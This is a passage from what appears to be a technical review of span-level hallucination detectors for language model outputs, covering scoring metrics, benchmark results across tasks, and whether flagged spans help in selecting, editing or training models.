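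The scores for OLMo 3, an open model, are suspiciously close to the baseline on all three tasks. Huang and Lane used a program to optimise its prompt, which raised its score on questions from 0.54 to 0.79 but lowered its score on data-to-text from 0.50 to 0.36. They count the rise among the gains from optimisation. Scoring by sentence hardly changes the results (0.79, 0.76 and 0.36), although it should raise the scores of a detector that finds errors but misplaces their boundaries. The optimised prompt therefore probably made the model mark almost nothing. Su and colleagues saw a similar drift towards empty lists when they used the same empty-match rule in a training reward.

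The baseline also varies widely within SHAM-Bench. In its older set of summaries, from Zhou and colleagues, 91% of the outputs contain hallucinations, so marking nothing would earn only 0.09. Marking every word would earn at least 0.47, because on average 46.6% of an output's words are hallucinated. A score of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of skill on those summaries, and on RAGTruth's questions it is lower than the score for marking nothing.

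The scoring rule doesn't explain every difference between the two sets of results. Dong and colleagues report that LettuceDetect had 64.0% precision and 55.9% recall on whole summaries, so it left about 632 of the 696 faithful summaries unmarked. Those summaries alone would give it a score of 632/900, or 0.70, without counting any errors it found. Its SHAM-Bench score of 0.695 is slightly lower, so it must have flagged more faithful summaries there, perhaps because the input format was different.

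The same caution applies to Llama 2, which trails LettuceDetect on all three RAGTruth tasks in the pooled results but leads it on the same three in SHAM-Bench. By the same calculation, the version that Niu and colleagues tested could have scored at most 0.83 on summaries, even with perfect boundaries. Huang and Lane's version scored 0.835, so it was probably a better-trained copy, and scoring alone can't explain the reversal.

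### Intersection over union

Some researchers use intersection over union (IoU), the share of all marked characters on which the detector and the annotators agree, instead of F1. Huang and Lane argue that the choice matters little, because IoU and F1 are computed from the same overlap and should rank systems similarly. For a single output, the two are directly related:

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

A higher IoU always means a higher F1, so the two measures can't disagree about which of two markings is better. The same holds for pooled counts. It doesn't hold for averages over outputs, which is how SHAM-Bench computes its scores. Suppose two detectors each mark two hallucinated outputs:

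| Detector | IoU on each output | Mean IoU | F1 on each output | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 and 0.62 | 0.62 |

Detector A has the higher mean IoU, but detector B has the higher mean F1. Converting IoU to F1 leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but raises every value in between, so averaging F1 favours a detector that locates most errors roughly over one that locates fewer errors exactly.

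The measures can disagree only to a limited extent, because F1 exceeds IoU by at most 0.17, when IoU is about 0.41. A detector that leads another by more than 0.17 on average F1 or average IoU must therefore lead on both. Huang and Lane's expectation holds for gaps that large, but many detectors differ by less. On RAGTruth's three tasks, for example, Llama 2 leads LettuceDetect by 0.03 to 0.14.

### Confidence and calibration

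F1 and IoU are computed from a definite set of marked positions, so a token classifier's result depends on its threshold. Measures such as AUC need no threshold, but Huang and Lane decided against them because several of their detectors return only a list of phrases, with no comparable scores.

They describe such measures as useful when confidence scores are calibrated. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are hallucinated. But AUC neither requires nor measures calibration. Halving every probability doesn't change the order of the tokens, so the AUC stays the same, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then mark nothing.

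Calibration needs its own test, and it isn't enough by itself either. About 4% of the words in RAGTruth's data-to-text outputs are hallucinated, so a detector that gave every word a probability of 0.04 would be well calibrated and unable to locate anything. One measure that reflects both qualities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability *p* and the label *y*:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

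Lower Brier scores are better. The constant detector would score about 0.038 despite having no information about individual words. Because a score that low can look excellent, any Brier score for this task should appear next to this baseline.

Running a generative detector several times and recording how often it marks each character could provide confidence scores. This would multiply the compute required, and the scores would still need a calibration check.

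### Weighting errors by severity

Character-level scoring weights each error by its length. For example, a medical summary might wrongly give a dose as "50 mg" and add the unsupported phrase "in a bright and friendly waiting room". The dose is 5 characters long and the phrase is 37. A detector that marks only the phrase gets an F1 of 0.94, while one that marks only the dose gets 0.21.

One remedy is to give each human-marked span *i* a weight *w*ᵢ for its severity and calculate

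weighted recall = Σ *w*ᵢ × (share of span *i* that the detector marked) / Σ *w*ᵢ

If the dose error has a weight of 10 and the waiting room error has a weight of 1, a detector that finds only the dose error has a recall of 0.91, and one that finds only the waiting room error has a recall of 0.09. Precision is harder to weight, because the human labels don't give false alarms a severity. The weights are also subjective, and a developer could choose them to raise a particular detector's score.

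Reporting recall separately for each type of error avoids this problem. Niu and colleagues do this for RAGTruth's four types, but they can't report precision by type because their detector doesn't classify the errors it finds. Their labels are also an imperfect guide to harm. They call evident hallucinations more severe, but an evident conflict can be as harmless as a misspelt name.

FaithBench's labels come closer to what a reader would care about, but SHAM-Bench merges questionable, benign and unwanted spans into a single hallucinated class. Missing a harmless piece of background knowledge then counts against a detector as much per word as missing a false claim. A benchmark could instead leave questionable spans out of the count, so that marking text on which people disagree would not affect a detector's score.

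### What to report

A detector's results are much easier to compare if they include:

- the unit counted, the threshold if there is one, and how the scoring program handles repeated or misquoted phrases;
- pooled precision, recall and F1 for each task, with the amount of hallucinated text in each, so that readers can calculate either kind of overall average;
- the share of faithful outputs left unmarked and the mean F1 on hallucinated outputs, as two separate figures, alongside any per-example score;
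- the scores for marking nothing and for marking everything on the same data;
- recall for each type of error, where the labels allow it;
- an interval that reflects the choice of test outputs as well as variation between runs.

The last item matters because variation between runs alone can greatly understate the uncertainty, as it would have for SOPO's lead over CAPO.

Publishing the predicted spans themselves would be better still, because anyone could then rescore a detector under a different rule or against corrected labels without rerunning it.

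## How detectors do on new tasks and subtle errors

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on RAGTruth, and their best-known scores are also on RAGTruth. Those scores don't show how well the detectors would handle other kinds of text, so Huang and Lane built SHAM-Bench to test this. Its 6,461 outputs come from six datasets with human span labels: RAGTruth, FaithBench, HalluEntity, Mu-SHROOM, the older outputs that Zhou and colleagues labelled, and FAVABench, a set of answers to open questions.

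| Task | Datasets | Outputs | Hallucinated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with passages | RAGTruth | 875 | 4% |
| Data-to-text | RAGTruth | 900 | 4% |
| Summaries | Zhou and colleagues, FaithBench, RAGTruth | 3,640 | 29% |
| Translations | Zhou and colleagues | 479 | 14% |
| Open questions | FAVABench, Mu-SHROOM | 415 | 21% |
| Biographies | HalluEntity | 152 | 23% |

The models wrote the biographies and the answers to open questions without a source text. GPT-5 retrieved relevant text afterwards for the detectors to check against. The labels therefore concern whether statements are true, and a detector may wrongly flag a true statement if the retrieved text omits it.

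### Results by task

The table gives token-level F1, averaged over outputs. FAVA, which Mishra and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a Llama 2 model trained on injected errors. It copies a text and puts markers around the unsupported parts. The PsiloQA detector is a small token classifier trained on the English answers in the PsiloQA dataset.

| Detector | Questions with passages | Data-to-text | Summaries | Translations | Open questions | Biographies | Mean |
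|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.469 | 0.398 | 0.367 | 0.354 | 0.518 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted with reasoning | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.402 | 0.525 | 0.498 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.833 | 0.614 | 0.541 | 0.382 | 0.324 | 0.198 | 0.482 |
| FAVA | 0.696 | 0.243 | 0.376 | 0.411 | 0.319 | 0.244 | 0.381 |
| PsiloQA detector | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.359 | 0.216 | 0.338 | 0.363 | 0.239 |

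Llama 2 has the highest mean, but GPT-5-mini's scores vary least across the six tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.12 to 0.21 for the trained detectors. When the unit is a whole sentence, GPT-5-mini has the highest mean, at 0.691, compared with 0.638 for both Llama 2 and LettuceDetect. Two of the seven methods, AlignScore and MiniCheck, give only sentence-level results.

Llama 2's lead depends on familiar data from RAGTruth, which supplies 41% of SHAM-Bench's outputs, including all of those for two tasks. Huang and Lane acknowledge that this favours detectors trained on RAGTruth. On the four tasks that remain when RAGTruth outputs are excluded, the published scores average 0.46 for GPT-5-mini, 0.37 for Llama 2 and 0.35 for LettuceDetect. Of these detectors, GPT-5-mini, the prompted model, is therefore the safest choice for unfamiliar text. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues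 (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, similarly found that a plain prompted judge was competitive on benchmarks with retrieved sources, although every detector they tested had ample room for improvement.

Llama 2's score falls from 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries to 0.323 on FaithBench's. This drop overstates the loss of skill, because a detector that marked nothing would score 0.773 on RAGTruth but at most about 0.27 on FaithBench, where at least 73% of the summaries contain a marked span. Llama 2 beats those scores by about 0.06 on RAGTruth and at least 0.05 on FaithBench. FaithBench is also designed to be difficult, and even GPT-5-mini scores only 0.387.

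FAVA scores 0.761 on RAGTruth's summaries but only 0.235 on FAVABench, its developers' own benchmark. The higher score may simply come from leaving most of the faithful outputs unmarked, since FAVA scores below the mark-nothing baseline on all three RAGTruth tasks. Huang and Lane suggest instead that RAGTruth's summaries and answers resemble FAVA's training format.

### Error rates learned in training

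Huang and Lane argue that trained detectors reproduce the error rate of their training data. Most summaries in RAGTruth's training set contain few or no hallucinated words, and Llama 2 trained on it still predicts low error rates on FaithBench and on Zhou and colleagues' summaries, where errors are much more common. It scores 0.357 on Zhou and colleagues' summaries, which is less than a detector would score by marking every word as an error.

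The PsiloQA detector makes the opposite mistake and marks too much text. In its training data, 96% of the examples contain a hallucination. On RAGTruth, its scores imply that it left at most 9% of the faithful answers and 7% of the faithful summaries unmarked. In the biographies, where 23% of the words are hallucinated, its recall is 0.99 and its precision is 0.24, so it must have marked nearly everything. It scores highest on Mu-SHROOM (0.556) and on Zhou and colleagues' summaries (0.547), where marking too much only slightly lowers the score.

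The error rate in the training data can't explain all the results. LettuceDetect and Llama 2 were both trained on RAGTruth, yet LettuceDetect flags too much text in Zhou and colleagues' summaries, with a recall of 0.75 against Llama 2's 0.42. SOPO was also trained on RAGTruth, but in tests by Dong and colleagues it scored a span-F1 of 73.9 on PsiloQA's English answers. A detector that marked as little text as RAGTruth's annotators did could hardly reach that score, although marking every answer in full would probably score around 60.

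A direct test would be to train one detector several times on the same kind of text, changing only the share of faithful examples. Huang and Lane didn't do this. The closest evidence is Liu and colleagues' finding that adding mostly hallucinated answers to the training data made their detector flag too much.

Huang and Lane advise developers to include enough examples of rare error types in the training set while keeping the overall error rate close to the rate expected in use. They think an equal split between faithful and hallucinated examples isn't enough. A publisher whose summaries are mostly correct would need many correct summaries in the training set, or the detector could give its editors too many false alarms.

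### Reasoning and prompt optimisation

Reasoning improved the mean score of all three models that Huang and Lane prompted:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning and an optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.425 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.298 | 0.442 | 0.446 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.383 | 0.425 | 0.435 |

They write that reasoning helps on every task, but their results contain three exceptions. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B did slightly worse on biographies and translations, and OLMo 3 fell from 0.670 to 0.539 on questions with passages. The two OLMo versions were also trained separately, so reasoning isn't the only difference between them.

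Over half of Qwen3-4B's gain from reasoning comes from questions with passages, where its F1 rose from 0.176 to 0.647. Most of those answers are faithful, and without reasoning the model flagged nearly all of them. Dong and colleagues tested a similar pair of Qwen3-4B models with pooled scoring, which gives no credit for leaving a faithful output unmarked. Their reasoning model scored one point higher on questions (34.7 against 33.7) and 14 points higher on data-to-text (49.8 against 35.7).

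GPT-5-mini's largest gain in SHAM-Bench was also on data-to-text, from 0.321 to 0.528. Its precision nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.51, while recall rose from 0.58 to 0.64, plausibly because a model can use written steps to find the right field and compare its value with the sentence, instead of flagging whatever looks unfamiliar.

Prompt optimisation had little overall effect. A program rewrote the instructions after trying them on five examples from each part of the benchmark. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.495 to 0.532 on summaries, but fell from 0.525 to 0.476 on biographies and from 0.402 to 0.364 on open questions. The fall on open questions came entirely from Mu-SHROOM, where the new prompt made the model mark more text and precision dropped from 0.55 to 0.41. Huang and Lane suspect that the program fitted the instructions too closely to its few examples.

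### Detectors that have only seen prose

Structured records are a particular problem for detectors that learned only from ordinary text. On RAGTruth's data-to-text outputs, sentence-level F1 was:

| Detector | Sentence-level F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.752 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.717 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted with reasoning | 0.635 |
| MiniCheck | 0.492 |
| AlignScore | 0.290 |
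| FAVA | 0.268 |
| PsiloQA detector | 0.214 |

A detector that marked nothing would score about 0.36, more than AlignScore, FAVA or the PsiloQA detector. AlignScore's precision was 0.25 and its recall 0.43, so it flagged many supported sentences and missed over half of the errors. Huang and Lane think AlignScore had not been trained on records in JSON, a format of nested field names and values, and treated sentences based on them as unsupported. MiniCheck may have done better because the tested version started from a larger language model that had probably been trained on more structured data.

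Neither explanation has been tested directly. One could test them by rewriting each record as plain sentences and running AlignScore again. If its score recovered, the format would be the cause; otherwise, the difficulty would more likely lie in the content, such as blank fields or comparisons between opening times.

### Code, tool output and documents

Software assistants also write from supplied material when they propose changes to existing code or summarise the output of programs, such as a list of failed tests. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) presents 74,285 examples built from code, tool output, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages. Half of the examples contain an injected error.

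The code examples start from real fixes to reported software problems, which serve as correct answers. A language model then proposes one or two small replacements, and a program applies them and records their exact positions. For instance, the altered call `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)` uses an invented function name, and the label covers only `set_active_device`. The program rejects an edit if it changes too much of the answer or if the supposedly invented name already appears in the evidence. About half of the code edits pass these checks.

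A correct answer may also mention a function from a file that isn't in the supplied context, and a detector couldn't tell that function from an invented one. Kovács and colleagues therefore add the missing definitions, including those from external libraries. They reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set with help from a language model and kept 2,015. The labels for the other new sources rely on automatic checks.

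They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the new data, RAGTruth and PsiloQA to list the unsupported phrases. The table compares the span-F1 of this model, a smaller token classifier trained on the same mixture, and gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model that they prompted but did not train.

| Source | Trained 2B model | Trained token classifier | Prompted gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
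| Code | 0.602 | 0.508 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.588 | 0.331 |
| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.579 | 0.602 |
| Software documentation | 0.866 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia | 0.817 | 0.708 | 0.658 |
| PsiloQA | 0.732 | 0.714 | Not tested |
| RAGTruth | 0.574 | 0.528 | Not tested |
| All | 0.689 | 0.642 | Not tested |

On code, the original LettuceDetect scored 0.17. Its input limit may have cut off part of the evidence, and the material was unfamiliar. The best prompted model, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, reached 0.22 when given instructions written for code. It found 59% of the erroneous text, but only 13% of the text it marked was actually erroneous.

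Kovács and colleagues found that prompted models often flagged correct new code because it didn't appear in the repository. A software fix is supposed to contain new code, so code isn't wrong just because it's missing from the repository. The detector has to judge whether the user's request justifies each new line and whether the functions it calls exist. In a small follow-up test, models also treated missing context as proof that a reference was invented, and misquoted the text they were flagging.

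Whole-answer detectors did no better on code. MiniCheck had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, the same as if it had flagged every answer. Three other whole-answer detectors had F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.66.

The trained model leads on code partly because the same procedure injected the errors in its training and test sets, although the code in the two sets comes from different repositories. On RAGTruth, where the errors arose naturally and people marked them, the 2B model's F1 of 0.574 is below LettuceDetect's 0.589 and SOPO's 0.633. Its advantage on code therefore doesn't extend to ordinary text, and no comparable set of human-labelled natural errors in code shows how much of the advantage would remain on such errors.

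### Injected and natural errors

Injected errors can differ from natural ones in kind, number and style, and Belikova and Rykov warn that a detector may learn traces of how someone built the dataset.

Translation shows most clearly how training errors can differ in kind from real ones. Zhou and colleagues trained their detector on sentences that a language model had corrupted and then reconstructed, which produced fluent text with altered meaning. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites a later argument that real translation systems fail in other ways, such as repeating text or producing output unrelated to the source. A detector trained only on small word changes may miss these failures.

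*OptArgus* (2026) tests detectors on mathematical models that language models wrote from problem descriptions. It reports that a natural output may contain several errors that affect one another, whereas an injected example has a single isolated error. In a restaurant description, a wrong total might likewise lead to a wrong comparison two sentences later, and an annotator would have to decide whether to mark one error or two.

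A detector can succeed without checking any facts if false texts differ in style from true ones. In *Lost in Speech* (2026), one detector trained on synthetic errors flagged 35% of a set of truthful Russian articles, but flagged all of them after a machine rewrote them without changing their facts. A second detector flagged 59% of the rewritten articles and 89% of those with synthetic errors, so it responded to both style and content. Both detectors still did at least as well on real false articles as on synthetic ones.

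The code examples could have a similar weakness. Human developers wrote most of each original fix, while a language model wrote the erroneous words, so a detector might learn to spot the change of author. That clue would be missing from an answer written entirely by one language model.

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews. A detector trained only on injected errors found all 20 real hallucinations in a set of 1,161 conference reviews. It also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the correct reviews, or roughly 250, so more than nine in ten of its flags were false. In another test, its results barely changed when different language models injected the errors. This suggests that it hadn't just learned to recognize one model's errors, although the injection procedure stayed the same.

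### Results on newer models

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including several from 2026, on injected errors in English and Chinese. In the text part, models had to find false statements using their own knowledge, without a source. In the agent part, they judged records of AI systems carrying out tasks with tools, where an error might be misreading a tool's output. The agent part is closer to faithfulness checking because the record contains the evidence. The table gives the English results.

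| Model | Text: accuracy | Text: span-F1 | Agent records: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 47.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 42.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.3 | 42.6 | 70.7 |

Accuracy gives half credit for answering "uncertain". A language model decided which spans matched, so these span scores aren't comparable with character-level F1. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far better than the others at finding false statements from memory, but GPT-5.4 located them no better than the older GPT-5-mini. On agent records, the newer models did hardly any better than GPT-5-mini. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

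Qiu and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models on 5,000 pairs of correct and altered examples. Both improved on the benchmark and on Chinese text from outside it, but got worse on outside English text and agent records. Across the 14 models without this training, benchmark scores correlated strongly with the ability to detect natural hallucinations. Injected errors may therefore be good enough for ranking general-purpose models even when they are poor training data for a specialised detector.

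### Subtle errors that remain

Excluding misses that Huang and Lane attribute to doubtful labels, GPT-5-mini missed about 880 human-marked spans in SHAM-Bench, or 9% of the total. These misses fall into four types. The first and third examples below are invented.

| Type | What is wrong with the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | It makes a supported claim broader, stronger or more certain | One reviewer praises the service, and the output says that guests praise it |
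| Unsupported detail | It adds a specific fact that the source doesn't give | The record leaves the atmosphere blank, and the output calls the restaurant "casual" |
| Misattribution | It attaches information to the wrong thing or source | The output credits the first passage with advice from the second |
| Evaluative wording | It adds a judgement that the source doesn't make | The output calls a restaurant "cozy" |

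Overgeneralisation and evaluative wording can be hard to detect because the source often contains something similar, and the error is in how far the output goes beyond it. Changing a singular to a plural, such as "one guest" to "guests", may matter a great deal in a medical summary but very little in a restaurant description.

Some of the unsupported details come from treating a blank field as a fact. The prompt Huang and Lane used didn't include RAGTruth's rule on blank fields, so better instructions might help the detector catch some of these errors. Misattribution needs a different fix because every word of the claim may appear in the source, so the detector has to check which passage or person the claim belongs to.

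Trained detectors also have trouble with isolated errors. Dong and colleagues found that RAGTruth outputs with exactly one hallucinated span were among the hardest, because the detector has to find that span without flagging the correct text around it. SOPO's average F1 on these outputs was 0.58, and scores generally fell as the sources got longer.

Kovács and colleagues found that the hardest errors to detect in code include wrong fields and conditions that use only real names from the repository. A detector can catch an invented function by searching for its definition. But when a fix checks the wrong field, every name in it exists, so the detector can find the mistake only by comparing the fix with the user's request.

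## What span labels are used for and whether they help

Span labels cost more than whole-text labels and are harder to predict, so they should let people do something that a single score doesn't. Huang and Lane suggest using them to correct outputs and to train models to hallucinate less. The clearest test would be to give the same editor or model a detector's results with and without the positions of the flagged spans. Researchers have hardly ever done this, so most of the evidence is indirect.

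### Choosing between candidate outputs

Niu and colleagues used their trained Llama 2 13B detector to choose between two models' outputs for each of the 450 inputs in RAGTruth's test set. Under one rule, they chose the output with fewer flagged spans and broke ties at random. Under a stricter rule, they accepted only an output with no flagged spans. The table shows how many of the chosen outputs contained a hallucination.

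| Pair of models | Random choice | Fewer flagged spans | No flagged spans | Inputs with an unflagged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.4% | 41.1% | 19.3% | 328 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 | 9.8% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 448 |

The stricter rule needs only a whole-text label, and the first rule's span counts seem to have added almost nothing. For the weaker pair, both rules pick an unflagged output on the same 328 inputs, and about 63 of those outputs were hallucinated. The first rule picked 185 hallucinated outputs overall, so about 122 came from the 122 inputs where the detector had flagged both candidates. Nearly every output it chose for those inputs was hallucinated, even though each had no more flags than the other candidate.

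Choosing an unflagged output when there was one, and either output otherwise, would therefore have scored about the same as counting spans. Counting spans may still have led to outputs with fewer errors, but Niu and colleagues report only whether each chosen output had any errors.

The 19.3% also overstates the improvement, because it leaves out the 122 hardest inputs. If a random choice was wrong on nearly all of those 122, it was wrong on about 35% of the other 328, and the stricter rule reduced that rate from 35% to 19%. Niu and colleagues suggest generating more candidates so that more inputs have an unflagged output.

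### Repairing the flagged words

Span labels should matter most for repair, because an editor has to know what to change. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) introduces FAVA, which finds and corrects errors in one step. A search program retrieves five Wikipedia passages, and a language model then marks wrong words for deletion, names the type of error and inserts a correction if there is one. For example, it replaces a wrong date of birth with the right one, but it can only delete a claim about a footballer's famous "airplane kick" because there is no correction to insert.

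Mishra and colleagues trained FAVA to undo errors in about 35,000 artificial examples. To create the examples, ChatGPT rewrote Wikipedia passages in different styles, then ChatGPT and GPT-4 inserted errors one type at a time. Mishra and colleagues tested FAVA's edits on biographies, using FActScore to measure the share of supported claims.

| Editor | ChatGPT's biographies | Alpaca 13B's | Alpaca 7B's |
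|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 58.6 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT, prompted with retrieved passages | 62.7 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
| FAVA | 70.0 | 51.8 | 43.2 |

ChatGPT made its own biographies worse when it edited them. Mishra and colleagues found that it often confused the error types and reported too many contradictions and opinions, so editing with a poor detector can be worse than not editing. FAVA's FActScore gain on Alpaca 13B's text depended heavily on the evidence, rising from 1.7 points with one retrieved passage to 7.6 when the passages included the introduction to the person's article. An editor working from a supplied source wouldn't have to search for the right passages. FActScore also goes up when an editor deletes unsupported claims, so the gains don't show how often FAVA found the right correction.

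*FRED* (2025) applies the same approach to finance. On FAVA's dataset, its fine-tuned version of Phi-4, a small open model, detected errors better than OpenAI's o3.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether error positions help. In this study, Llama 3.1 8B turned hospital notes into discharge instructions and then revised them. In some versions, a detector pointed out unsupported content before each revision. The detector was either MedCAT, which matches medical terms in the summary and the notes, or a prompted language model. Clinicians counted the hallucinations without knowing which method had produced each summary.

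| Method | Baseless information | Conflicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with a prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training, no revision | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Without a detector, the model removed most of its conflicts but added unsupported details, and unsupported medications rose from one to six. Revision with the prompted detector left fewer errors in total (22, compared with 31 without a detector), but the counts are small. If errors occurred independently, the gap would be only about 1.2 standard deviations. The version without a detector also had no whole-text verdict, so the experiment can't show whether any benefit came from knowing where the errors were or just from knowing that the text contained errors.

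### Training the model that writes

A whole-text label is a poor training signal because most of a faulty summary is usually accurate. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in news summaries by Llama 3.1 8B that contained an error, only about 8% to 12% of the tokens were hallucinated. Penalising the entire summary would also discourage the model from producing the accurate 90% or so.

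They collected 111,897 summaries of news articles and chat conversations by four small models and had GPT-4o mark the unfaithful spans. About 57% of the summaries had none. The training loss for these faithful summaries is

−(1 − ε) × Σₜ log *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gives token *t*, and ε sets how much weight the unfaithful summaries receive. For an unfaithful summary, only the set *H* of hallucinated tokens counts. Two of the methods differ in how they penalise those tokens:

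gradient ascent: ε × Σₜ∈*H* log *p*ₜ

unlikelihood training: −ε × Σₜ∈*H* log(1 − *p*ₜ)

Both losses fall as the hallucinated tokens become less probable. When a token's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.01, its unlikelihood term (before weighting by ε) falls from 0.69 to 0.01, close to its minimum of zero. Its gradient ascent term falls from −0.69 to −4.6 and has no minimum. This probably explains why gradient ascent worked only with ε at about 0.01, and why larger values eventually left the model unable to write coherent text.

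The third method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on hallucinated ones. It adds the first copy's change in weights to the original model and subtracts the second copy's:

new weights = original weights + (1 − ε) × faithful change − ε × hallucinated change

The table gives GPT-4o's average consistency scores for summaries of chat conversations, on a five-point scale. The baseline learned only from faithful summaries.

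| Model | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

Unlikelihood training improved every model, and AlignScore, which doesn't depend on GPT-4o, also rose in each case. The AlignScore result matters because GPT-4o both marked the training spans and graded the results, so a model could have scored higher by learning GPT-4o's preferences. Huang and colleagues didn't have human readers check the summaries.

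The results also do not show that the positions were responsible. The baseline was not trained on any unfaithful summaries, and no version was trained on unfaithful summaries with only a whole-text label. Task vector negation, the best method for the two larger models, may not need positions, because its formula only requires sorting the summaries into faithful and hallucinated ones.

Training on whole-summary comparisons can work well, as the last row of the medical table shows. Seethakantha and colleagues paired each original summary with its detector-guided revision and trained the model to prefer the revision. Hallucinations fell from 29 to 15, with no detector needed after training. All of the improvement was in baseless information, and the number of conflicts stayed at eight.

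The preference training did not use span labels directly, but the detector's findings influenced the summary pairs. When a revision changes only a few words, the model can learn what to avoid from the difference between the two summaries. Training on pairs made by revising summaries without a detector would have been a useful control.

### Rewarding corrections to single claims

Besides training detectors, reinforcement learning can use spans to reward the model that writes the text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemma 3 12B, an open model that answered factual questions from memory. The paper used probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input.

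1. One probe finds each checkable claim in the answer, and a second estimates the probability that it is hallucinated.
2. If the probability is high, the model sees the claim again and chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Another probe scores the retraction or correction. Prasad and colleagues trained it to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, at roughly a hundredth of the cost.
4. The model learns from this score, multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance.

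The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer errors in its first draft, while 13 came from the corrections themselves and 35 from the model writing more carefully after seeing corrections inserted into its answer. The untrained model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so about half of the benefit didn't require the new rewards.

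Detection also limits how much the system can fix. The monitoring probes had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. The model corrected or retracted 58% of the hallucinations they detected, which is about a third of all its hallucinations.

A single score would work poorly here because an answer contained about 63 checkable claims on average, and the score would not identify which one the model should reconsider. But Prasad and colleagues tested whether claims were true of the world, and nobody has shown that the same rewards would work for faithfulness to a supplied source.

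### Showing highlights to a reader

Few studies measure whether readers catch more errors when a detector highlights them. One of the most realistic is *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), which examines translation, where the editor has the source text alongside the output. The study recruited 42 professional translators and used machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. In the main test, 24 of the translators corrected the same texts, some without highlights and others with highlights from one of two automatic detectors or from earlier human edits.

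Highlights didn't make the translators consistently faster, but they did help them correct more of the 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed statements and changed numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those without. Even so, most of the translators with highlights said these hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

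Even the human-made highlights brought only modest gains, so better detection may not be enough to make highlights useful. With highlights, Italian translators edited more than twice as much text, while Dutch translators edited about a third less. Each condition had only three translators per language, so personal habits could explain some of this difference.

Other studies mostly ask people what they think of the highlights. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested several designs with 208 participants, who preferred to see every phrase coloured by its factuality score. They found such answers easier to check and trusted them more. In *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), participants trusted answers more when doubtful content was removed or made vague than when it was highlighted, though higher trust is an improvement only if the remaining text is reliable.

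An earlier experiment in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) seems more encouraging. After seeing factuality scores, people who had initially put little trust in an answer trusted it more, and those who had trusted it a lot trusted it less. However, extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when people rate something again, so the scores may not have caused all of the change.

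### Trust in the text without a flag

Readers may take the absence of a highlight as a sign that someone has checked the text. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one person thought a high-confidence label meant the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had small effects on how accurate an answer seemed, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. The labels and sources applied to whole answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether highlighted spans would do better.

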